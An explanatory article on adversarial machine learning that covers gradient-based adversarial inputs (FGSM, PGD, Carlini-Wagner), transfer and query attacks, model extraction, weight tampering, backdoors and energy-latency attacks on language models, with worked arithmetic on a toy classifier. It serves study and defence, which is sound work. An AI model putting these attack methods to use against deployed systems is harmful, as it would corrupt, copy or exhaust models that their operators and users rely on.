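# Adversarial inputs, model theft and parameter tampering: how attacks corrupt or exhaust AI models, and the defences

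## What a trained model consists of and where it can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers fitted to data, and only a little on rules that a programmer wrote, so it can be attacked in ways that ordinary software cannot. An attacker may alter an image slightly so that the model mislabels it, query the model thousands of times to copy it, or change a few of its stored numbers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, cites well-known cases in which altered images made a vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign and made self-driving cars swerve into the oncoming lane. Other attacks leave the answers correct but increase the computation needed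 to produce them.

### How a model turns an input into an answer

Take a very small model, a linear classifier. It accepts 1,000 numbers x₁, x₂, …, x₁₀₀₀, each between 0 and 1; they could be the brightness of 1,000 pixels. It has one weight for each input, and every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. It also has a bias b, a single number that shifts every score by the same amount. To reach a decision, the classifier multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias:

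s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b

The decision is positive if the score s exceeds zero and negative otherwise. Real training would produce less tidy weights, but these keep the arithmetic short enough to follow an attack by hand, whether it comes through the input, the answers or the stored numbers.

The formula is the model's architecture, which defines the calculation, and the 1,000 weights and the bias are its parameters, the stored numbers it uses. A neural network stacks many weighted sums of this kind in layers, with a simple non-linear step between them. A large language model has billions of parameters, but it still consists of an architecture and parameters. In a common format that uses 32 bits per number, the linear classifier's parameters occupy 32,032 bits of memory. The formula doesn't check the parameters, so if one stored bit changes from 0 to 1 (a bit flip), the calculation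 uses the altered weight or bias.

The score s is a logit, a raw score that a model computes before converting it into a probability. With two classes, the standard conversion is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 0 gives the positive class a probability of 50% and a score of 0.8 gives about 69%. With more classes, the model computes one logit for each, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one. Some services return these probabilities to the user and others return only the most likely label. This difference matters a lot to an attacker who has only the service's outputs to work with.

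Training is the search for good parameters. Developers run the model on examples with known answers and measure its error with a loss, a number that grows as the model's probability for the correct answer falls. A common loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. For an input that scores 0.8, the loss is about 0.37 if the correct answer is positive and about 1.17 if it is negative. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases. The training program moves every parameter a small step against its slope to reduce the loss, then repeats with more examples.

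Developers need the slope of the error for each weight wᵢ, which for the linear classifier is (p − y)xᵢ, where y is 1 if the correct answer is positive and 0 if it is negative. If the weights are held fixed and the input varies instead, the slope for input xᵢ is (p − y)wᵢ. Attackers want these input slopes because they show which changes to an image or a text would increase the error, and gradient methods for computing adversarial inputs start from them.

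After training, developers usually freeze the parameters and run the model on new inputs, a stage called inference or deployment. However, *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide by staff of the Japan AI Safety Institute, assumes that a typical system's operators keep fine-tuning the model on data from its daily use. Someone who can only send inputs to such a system may therefore also be supplying its future training data.

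A language model is in effect a classifier that runs in a loop. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The surrounding software picks a token from the resulting probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The loop stops when the software picks a special end-of-sequence token or the output reaches a limit set by the operator. The linear classifier performs 1,000 multiplications whatever its input, but a language model that produces ten times as many tokens does at least roughly ten times the work to produce them. An input that postpones the end-of-sequence token therefore costs the operator money, even if every sentence in the output is true. Researchers call an attack that increases computation, energy use or running time an energy-latency attack.

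### What an attacker can damage

Security engineers classify attacks by the property they violate. An attack on integrity makes a system perform against its intended purpose, as when a classifier accepts what it should reject. An attack on availability denies other people timely and reliable use of the system. An attack on confidentiality leaks information the owner meant to restrict, such as the training data or the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call confidentiality attacks "privacy" attacks, as is usual in the research field, and include theft of a model's weights or architecture among them.

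An attack at one stage can cause harm at another. Someone who poisons the training data acts before deployment, but the harm reaches users afterwards. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker usually has to act at both stages, planting the trigger in the training examples and later including it in an input to the finished model.

### What an attacker knows and can reach

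Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and settings. They concede that this is a very strong assumption, but they make it because it tests a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and uses the same interface as any customer. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. For instance, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters.

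Under the strict definition, an attacker who has all of a model's parameters but has never seen its training data is only a gray-box attacker. Most researchers use "white-box" more loosely, for any attack made with access to the parameters. This looser definition is more useful because an attacker needs only the parameters to compute a gradient. It also makes the white-box assumption look less extreme, since anyone who downloads a model's published weights can carry out a white-box attack. An attacker may also know about the defences, and an attack designed for the particular defence it faces is called an adaptive attack.

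An attacker's access, meaning what they can touch, is separate from their knowledge. Access to the input is the least demanding kind. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) tabulates published attacks with the basic capability each one assumes. For many, including some that cause wrong answers and some that waste computation, that capability is just "input to the model". An attacker can sometimes supply input without contacting the service directly, for example by putting up a sticker on a street where a car's camera will see it.

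An attacker who also sees the linear classifier's answers can use them to learn about its parameters. Each query returns a decision or a score, and each score gives one equation in the 1,001 unknown parameters. Every attack in the Japan AI Safety Institute's table of model-extraction attacks assumes only that the attacker can make many queries. Attackers can also use repeated queries to find out what was in the training data or to search for an adversarial input by trial and error.

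Read access to the stored weights turns a black-box attack into a white-box one, because the attacker can copy the model and compute gradients without sending the operator any suspicious queries. With write access, the attacker can alter the model so that it misbehaves for ordinary users, and no longer needs crafted inputs.

Attackers can target more in a model file than its parameters. Depending on the format, the file may also hold the architecture and instructions that the loading software will execute. An attacker may only need to publish a doctored model and wait for people to download it. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists distribution of a malicious model as the route to what it calls code injection, which compromises the whole system. The attacker can then carry out any other attack, including conventional ones.

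Attackers can also target the hardware. The parameters must sit in memory while the model runs, and memory chips and processors leak information and make errors. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists published attacks in which researchers used access to physical memory to steal image models and to make them malfunction. In others, researchers used the processor's cache, a small fast memory close to the processing cores, to recover the inputs and outputs of language models. Software alone can sometimes carry out an attack on physical memory. The standard example is Rowhammer, a fault in which rapid access to one row of memory cells flips bits in nearby rows.

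### How one attack prepares another

Much of the research treats these kinds of access as separate problems. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, object to this and collect results in which one attack makes another more or less likely to succeed. The most important link here is that copying a model helps an attacker find adversarial inputs for the original. A black-box attacker cannot compute gradients on a model whose parameters are secret, but can train a substitute on the model's answers, compute adversarial inputs on the substitute, and send them to the original. These inputs do not always work, but they work often enough to make copying a worthwhile first step. A limit on queries meant to prevent copying is therefore also a partial defence against adversarial inputs.

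An extracted model can also help an attacker recover training data, and poisoned training data can make it easier to tell whether a given person's record was in the training set. But Wang and Luan cite one experiment in which a backdoor made later extraction of the model less effective.

Tampering with a model's weights can harm either its integrity or its availability, depending on which weights the attacker changes. In a language model, the end-of-sequence token has a logit like any other token, and the same parameters produce all of the logits. A change to those parameters may raise the logit of a wrong word, which makes the answer false, or lower the logit of the end-of-sequence token, which makes the answer run on. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists both malfunction and wasted computation as effects of model poisoning, its term for modifying a model or its training program. It cites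 attacks on several kinds of model for malfunction, but only one work, on image networks, for wasted computation.

### How official catalogues group the risks

Government bodies in China, Japan and the United States have each published a catalogue of these attacks, and each sorts them differently. China's is the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity standards, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's most influential AI standards body. The framework has two relevant entries under risks from models and algorithms. The "stealing and tampering" entry covers attackers stealing or modifying a model's parameters, structure and functions, or inserting a backdoor into them. The results can include trade-secret leaks, wrong decisions and operational failures. The "adversarial attack" entry covers crafted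 inputs that mislead a model. The framework lists malicious consumption of computing resources separately, as a risk to computing infrastructure. That category fits flooding a data centre with requests better than it fits sending a single sentence that a model takes very long to process.

The committee released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by the European standards bodies' expert in China, the new version keeps the overall structure, adds a class of "derivative" risks such as job losses, and grades risks on five levels from low to extremely serious. It still covers adversarial attacks, which Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) lists among the technical risks, alongside robustness. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework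 to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary with a translation of the official announcement, lists adversarial training (training a model on adversarial inputs so it learns to handle them) among the recommended countermeasures. The announcement describes the framework as a technical document, not a regulation.

The Japan AI Safety Institute classifies attacks by method. It distinguishes twelve types on four surfaces (training, model, input and output), then maps each type to its effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues instead begin by separating predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones, such as chatbots. They then divide attacks by the attacker's objective, and finally identify the capabilities each attack requires. The NIST taxonomy is voluntary guidance.

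Kiribuchi and colleagues complain that NIST's scheme counts the same thing several times, with three identifiers for model poisoning depending on whether it harms availability, integrity or the supply chain. The complaint is fair for a reader who wants to understand an attack, but an operator who wants to know everything that could take a service offline may still prefer NIST's arrangement. Sorting by method, as the 2026 Japanese tables do, has not removed all overlap either. The tables cite the same work on language models under both evasion (inputs that cause wrong results) and energy-latency attacks.

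Attacks through memory hardware fit the existing catalogues least well. When Kiribuchi and colleagues matched their 2025 list of eleven attacks to the other catalogues, the nearest NIST entry they found for Rowhammer was model extraction, which covers stealing a model, not corrupting it. They found no entry for it in ATLAS, a widely used knowledge base of attacks on AI systems from the US research organisation MITRE. The 2026 Japanese edition no longer lists Rowhammer separately, but has a broader "side-channel" category that covers both leaks and malfunctions caused through memory.

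## How adversarial inputs are computed, and why they exist

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often only slightly, so that a model handles it wrongly. An attacker who has the model's parameters, written θ, can compute one by keeping them fixed and changing the input to raise the loss. Write x for the original input, y for its correct label and δ for the change, or perturbation. The attacker's problem is then:

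maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and the norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. For images, x + δ must also be a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

### Measuring the size of a change

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three most widely used norms. The L0 norm counts how many pixels differ from the original. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel. A limit on the L0 norm therefore lets the attacker change a few pixels completely, while a limit on the L∞ norm lets them change every pixel a little.

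Carlini and Wagner point out that no norm matches human perception perfectly, so a small ε doesn't guarantee an invisible change. The choice of norm also affects how strong a model looks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, warn that a model that resists changes spread across the whole image may be much weaker against changes to a few pixels, and that the usual benchmarks don't test for this.

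An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer t, so the attacker lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for the correct answer y. Targeted attacks are harder, and with 1,000 classes some targets are much harder to reach than others. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the two kinds of attack are the same.

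### The attack on the linear classifier

Suppose the linear classifier gives a positive image a score of +2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. The attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.03, the L∞ budget. The slope of the loss with respect to pixel i is (p − y)wᵢ, which here is −0.12wᵢ, so the attacker raises the loss by darkening pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights.

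Each pixel moves by 0.03 and has a weight of size 0.1, so each one lowers the score by 0.003. The sizes of the 1,000 weights add up to 100, so all the pixels together lower the score by 0.03 × 100 = 3. The score falls from +2 to −1, the probability of the positive class falls to 27%, and the decision changes. This assumes only that every pixel's value starts between 0.03 and 0.97, which leaves room for the change.

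Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.03 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.09. A fall of 2 would be more than twenty times that. The attack works because all 1,000 changes push the score in the same direction.

The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, the attacker can shift the score by ε·m·n. With only ten inputs and weights of the same size, the same change to each pixel would shift the score by only 0.03. Random noise shifts the score only in proportion to the square root of n. Weights usually get smaller as inputs are added, which slows both kinds of growth, but the gap between the worst case and the random case still widens.

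The attacker can also look for the smallest change that flips the decision. In the L∞ norm, this is 0.02 per pixel, since 0.02 × 100 = 2. The same change measures about 0.63 in the L2 norm. In the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels, the attacker needs 40 pixels, because turning a mid-grey pixel fully black or white shifts the score by 0.05.

### The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

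Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were the first to compute adversarial inputs for deep networks. Their method, described in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, was slow because it ran a general-purpose optimiser many times for each image to search for the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen label. With changes that people could hardly see, they made the image network AlexNet label a varied set of photographs "ostrich".

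A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

∇ₓL is the list of input slopes. The attacker computes it once, keeps only the sign of each slope, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. This is the same attack as the one on the linear classifier above, and for such a classifier no other change within the L∞ budget raises the loss more. In a neural network the slopes change as the input moves, so the step only approximates the most damaging change.

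Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25 on pixels between 0 and 1. The error rate of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On photographs, a budget of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time.

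FGSM trades accuracy for speed, and on a network with strongly curved responses one large step can overshoot or head the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the slopes after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

α is the step size. If a step takes the input outside the budget, the projection Π moves it to the nearest point within the budget. For an L∞ budget, it clips any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and may repeat the run from other starting points, keeping the best result.

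Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether this procedure gets stuck. A neural network's loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and an attack that follows slopes uphill could easily stop at a low one. The researchers ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at widely separated peaks of nearly equal height. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but noted that their runs could not rule out a few isolated, much higher peaks.

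The benefit of the extra steps is clearest on networks trained to resist attack. Mądry and colleagues tested one such network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps, with both attacks at a budget of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Testing only with FGSM would have overestimated the network's resistance by about ten percentage points.

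They also cite an earlier evaluation that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.7. That figure can't reflect real resistance, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same grey.

### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the most damage. Carlini and Wagner returned to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed, which fixes the wrong answer and looks for the smallest change that produces it. The condition "the model must answer t" is awkward for an optimiser, because an answer either changes or doesn't and gives no slope to follow. They replaced it with a penalty:

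minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( highest logit of any class other than t − logit of t, −κ )

The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive while another class scores higher than t, and falls smoothly as the gap narrows. The constant κ sets the margin by which t must outscore every other class; at zero, a tie is enough. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c at which the attack succeeds. They write each altered pixel as ½(tanh(u) + 1) and optimise over u, which keeps every pixel in the valid range of 0 to 1.

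The most important choice was to use logits instead of the ordinary loss. When a model is very confident, its probabilities are almost flat near the original image, so the slope of the loss is tiny there and then grows suddenly. No single value of c suits both stages. In tests of seven penalties, the ordinary loss, which earlier work had mostly recommended, performed worst. The best penalty produced changes about a third as large.

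Multiplying all the linear classifier's weights and its bias by 100 changes neither its decisions nor the smallest change that flips each one, but it raises the score of +2 to +200. The probability now rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so p − y rounds to 0 and every slope of the loss becomes 0. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged, which makes the classifier appear immune. The slopes of the score itself are not 0, and an attack that follows them needs the same 0.02 per pixel as before.

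Something very similar had happened with defensive distillation, a published defence that trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. In earlier tests, attacks had succeeded 0.5% of the time. Carlini and Wagner found that the defence had made the logits about 100 times larger, which drove the slopes of the loss to zero. Their attacks succeeded on every image they tried.

They also built versions for the other norms. For L0 they solve the L2 problem, freeze the pixel that contributes least, and repeat until no solution remains. For L∞ they penalise every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold, then lower the threshold. On undefended networks the L0 and L2 attacks needed changes two to ten times smaller than the best earlier methods. The L∞ attack mainly improved reliability. When the targets were randomly chosen wrong classes on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs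 in 1,000 classes, FGSM succeeded 2% of the time, the iterated version 99% and the new attack 100%. The L2 attack typically took 10 to 100 times as long as most earlier ones, though never more than a few minutes per image.

An attack of this kind gives an upper limit on the smallest harmful change, since a better search might find a smaller one. From the smallest change found for each image, an evaluator can plot robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly, for every ε at once, rather than measure it at a single budget. The whole curve matters because, as Scionis and colleagues show, the curves of different models cross. When they moved away from the standard budget, 17 defended CIFAR-10 models changed rank by at least five places under the L2 norm.

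### One perturbation for many images

All of these methods compute a new perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes how to find a single perturbation v that changes the model's answer for most images. The procedure starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of sample images. For each image x, if the model still gives x + v the same label as x, the procedure computes the smallest extra change that would push x + v over the decision boundary, adds this change to v, and projects v back within the budget. It goes through the set repeatedly until v changes the label of a large enough share of the images.

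With 10,000 ImageNet training images and an L∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, the resulting perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new images, depending on the network. With only 500 images, one for every two classes, the perturbation still changed more than 30% of labels on GoogLeNet. A perturbation computed on VGG-19 also changed at least 53% of labels on each of five other networks.

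The attacker does the computing in advance. After that, altering an image takes one addition and needs no access to the model.

For the linear classifier, a universal perturbation is easy to find. The pattern that lowered one score by 3 lowers every score by 3, so it flips every positive image that scores 3 or less. A deep network has a curved boundary, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the best direction still varies much less from image to image than expected. They collected the smallest harmful perturbation for many images, and most of these perturbations lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random combination of the 100 most important directions fooled the network on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a completely random perturbation of the same L2 size.

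### Rare pockets or straight lines

The methods find adversarial examples but don't explain why an accurate network has so many. Szegedy and colleagues compared these examples with random noise. Networks still correctly classified about half of the digits that were so noisy people could hardly read them, but carefully chosen changes around one-sixteenth as large caused errors every time. They suggested that adversarial inputs form small pockets, so rare that ordinary test images almost never land in one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near almost every image, much like the rational numbers among the reals. They said they did not understand how common such inputs were.

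They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. Multiplied together, the limits for the eight layers come to nearly 800,000. This means the network could be very unstable, but as they noted, a large limit doesn't prove that harmful inputs exist. A small limit would have ruled them out.

The pocket account is hard to reconcile with another of their results. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training set. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the images crafted to fool the first, and 43% when they enlarged the changes by more than half. Random noise of that larger size caused an error rate of about 3%. If the pockets were accidents of one network's training, a network trained on different data should not share them.

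Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that networks are too linear. Developers choose components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train, so the arithmetic of the linear classifier applies to these networks too. If this explanation is right, simple linear models should also be vulnerable, a single step along the gradient should often be enough, and adversarial inputs should fill broad regions, so that moving further in the harmful direction keeps producing wrong answers. These predictions hold up, and Goodfellow and colleagues observed the last one when they varied ε.

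The account also explains why attacks transfer between models. If different networks all learn something close to the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes on the same inputs. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues crafted images against a deep network and gave them to a linear model. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% when a strongly non-linear model replaced the linear one.

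But the strict form of the claim is false. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each. If linearity in this sense were the cause, an image and its adversarial version should usually lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the regions along straight lines through the input space and found that the image and its altered version lay in different regions. The FGSM direction also crossed significantly more regions than a random direction did. Mądry and colleagues report that with larger budgets, some successful perturbations point against the initial gradient.

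A looser form of the linearity explanation still holds. Carlini and Wagner measured the target's logit along the line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. This can happen even when the line crosses many regions, if the slopes in those regions are similar. But linearity can't explain why training produces weights that respond to faint patterns, since a linear model could in principle ignore them.

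### Signals that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the faint patterns are real information. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, and label the two classes y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning that the feature's sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst change the budget allows to every input. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust.

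The linear classifier can illustrate the definitions with a hypothetical set of images. In positive images, each pixel with a positive weight is on average 0.01 brighter than mid-grey and each pixel with a negative weight is 0.01 darker. Negative images have the reverse pattern. Each pixel also varies at random by about 0.1, ten times as much as the signal, so nobody would see the pattern. Summed over 1,000 pixels, the signal gives average scores of +1 and −1 (with a suitable bias), while the random variation mostly cancels and leaves a spread of about 0.3. The classifier is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.03 can shift every score by 3 and make the classifier wrong on practically every image. The pattern is therefore a very useful but completely non-robust feature, and nothing in ordinary training discourages the classifier from using it.

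To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels all look wrong:

1. They took an image, say of a dog, and chose a target label, say "cat".
2. They added a small adversarial perturbation that made an ordinary trained network answer "cat". To a person the image still showed a dog.
3. They stored the altered image with the label "cat", and did the same for the whole training set.
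4. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new network achieved good accuracy, so the adversarial perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of cats. If the perturbations had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned nothing useful about real cats.

The choice of target labels rules out visible content as the source of good test accuracy. In one version, each image's target was chosen at random, so its visible content was almost unrelated to its label. In the other, every class had a fixed target, so that all dogs were labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible content would then call real dogs "cats" and do badly on the test, so good accuracy could only come from the non-robust features.

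In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took the opposite approach. They started from unrelated images and adjusted the pixels until a robust network's internal representation of each image matched its representation of a training image. The adjusted images kept mainly the features that the robust network used. Ordinary training on them produced a network with good accuracy both on clean images and under attack. When the procedure was repeated with an ordinary network in place of the robust one, the trained network was accurate on clean images but had almost no resistance to attack. Vulnerability is therefore at least partly a property of the data.

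The account predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between networks trained on similar data, because those networks will learn the same non-robust features. It also predicts that making a network robust will often reduce its accuracy somewhat, since the network has to give up useful signals. It doesn't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network learns nothing useful, so some are quirks of one model. Their theory is about data and labels, and doesn't explain how a network stores non-robust features internally.

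### Features that share dimensions

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store features internally. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 20 outputs has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more features if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Features that overlap interfere with one another. For example, if three features are evenly spaced at 120 degrees in two dimensions, switching one on at full strength produces a reading of −0.5 for each of the others.

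On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features that all overlap with one target feature, and their small contributions add up, as they do in the example of the 1,000 pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. These networks use more superposition when features are rarely active, so the researchers controlled it by changing how often each feature appeared. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Conversely, training the networks on adversarial inputs reduced superposition.

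Their evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, is less direct, because nobody has a method for changing superposition in it. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that try to separate a layer's output into individual features. These reconstructed the outputs of robust versions of ResNet18 more accurately than those of ordinary versions, as one would expect if fewer features overlapped. In the last layer they studied, images altered by PGD also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images. For images altered by FGSM, the ratio was only 1.02 in that layer, although it was about 1.3 in the early layers. A large increase in active features in the later layers therefore seems typical of strong attacks, but not of adversarial examples in general.

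Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause. It is not the only cause, because the linear classifier represents a single feature, its score, so nothing overlaps, yet a change of 0.02 per pixel makes it misclassify. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more modest claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

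They derived the most harmful perturbation from the overlaps in a small linear network and compared it with the one PGD found. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the derived direction is just the gradient of the gap between two logits, and PGD follows gradients. Their result on transfer is more informative. As the arrangement of features in separately trained networks became more alike, the share of attacks that carried over from one network to another rose from 5% to 98%. Similar data tends to produce similar arrangements, so this result adds a mechanism to Ilyas and colleagues' explanation.

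If superposition is the main reason adversarial inputs exist, a network large enough to give every feature its own dimension should be hard to attack. If non-robust features are the main reason, that network should remain vulnerable, because it would still rely on faint signals that an attacker can reverse.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two. Using the same kind of small network, Elimadi created 30 strong features and 70 weak ones to stand in for non-robust features. Networks trained on adversarial inputs dropped all 70 weak features and no strong ones at all four levels of sparsity tested. Ordinary training dropped no features at two of those levels. Elimadi concludes that training against attacks makes a network abandon non-robust features, which reduces superposition because the network has fewer features to store.

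Elimadi's settings make the exact match less surprising. The attack's budget was about 1, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. The attacker could therefore completely overwrite any weak feature, so keeping weak features was of little use to the network. The networks also reconstructed their inputs rather than classifying them. But if the same process occurs in real classifiers, the low superposition that Gorton and Lewis inferred in robust versions of ResNet18 could be a side effect of dropping non-robust features rather than the reason those versions resist attack.

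## Attacking a model through its answers alone

An attacker who cannot read a model's parameters can try a transfer attack, in which they compute an adversarial input on a substitute model and send it to the target. They can also try a query attack, in which they send the target many altered inputs and use each answer to choose the next alteration.

### Transfer from another model

The substitute may be a public model for the same task or one that the attacker has trained on the target's answers.

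Suppose the attacker's substitute for the linear classifier has weights of the right size, but some have the wrong sign. With a budget of 0.03 per pixel, each correct sign lowers the target's score by 0.003 and each wrong one raises it by as much. To flip an image that scores +2, the attacker needs at least 834 of the 1,000 signs to be right. Doubling the budget reduces this to 667.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a general version of this rule. If the loss is roughly linear near the image and the budget ε limits the L2 norm, then:

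increase in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₂ · cos φ

Here ∇ₓL is the target's input gradient and φ is the angle between it and the substitute's. For a white-box attacker cos φ is 1, so cos φ is the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers. With 834 correct signs, cos φ is 0.67. The formula also implies that a target with large input gradients is easier to fool, whichever substitute the attacker uses.

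A third factor is how much the substitute's loss would change if the attacker trained it on a different sample of the same kind of data. If the loss would change a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk of the substitute that the target doesn't share. Demontis and colleagues conclude that simpler models usually make better substitutes. They also recommend using the whole budget to make the substitute as confident as possible in its wrong answer, since an input that only just fools the substitute may not fool the target.

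Transfer also works between large image networks. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) altered 100 ImageNet photographs to fool one of five networks and then tested them on the other four. Those four classified only 5% to 39% of the altered photographs correctly, depending on the pair of networks. The changes were fairly large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the 0–255 scale. Changes smaller than 2 were enough to fool the original network but transferred poorly.

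Targeted attacks almost never transferred, and the second network gave the attacker's chosen label for at most 4% of the images. Liu and colleagues then attacked four networks at once, raising the average probability the networks gave the chosen label. The fifth network, which wasn't used in the attack, gave that label for 11% to 46% of the images. In the untargeted version, it classified at most 6% correctly, even though the changes were smaller than before. An image that fools four networks is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. Attackers with only one substitute can get some of the same benefit by randomly resizing or shifting the image before each gradient step, so the perturbation doesn't depend on an exact alignment of pixels.

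A similar architecture helps less reliably. Untargeted adversarial images made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 at least as often as images made on ResNet-50's close relatives, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. But the three ResNets were the easiest targets in the targeted ensemble attacks, and each time the ensemble included the other two.

Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular, which by the cosine formula should have made transfer very weak. Transfer was probably stronger than predicted because the formula holds only for small changes, while these attacks made large ones over many steps. When they plotted the decision boundaries of all five networks around one photograph, the boundaries lined up well. The gradient at the starting image is therefore a poor guide to whether a large change will transfer. The almost perpendicular gradients also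 count against the idea that large networks all learn nearly the same linear classifier.

They then tried the images on Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true content to 57% of the targeted images made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on the ensemble. It gave labels close to the attacker's choice to 2% and 18%, respectively. The researchers judged by eye which labels counted as unrelated or close.

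### Estimating the gradient from scores

If a service returns scores or probabilities, the attacker can measure the target's own slopes and doesn't need a substitute. *ZOO* (2017) uses finite differences. The attacker raises one input value slightly, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

gᵢ ≈ ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

The function f is the attacker's loss, computed from the returned probabilities. The vector eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere, and h is a small step, 0.0001 in these experiments. Each slope takes two queries, so the full gradient of the linear classifier takes 2,000. (Because that classifier's score is exactly linear, one query on the original image and one for each pixel would also do, 1,001 in all.)

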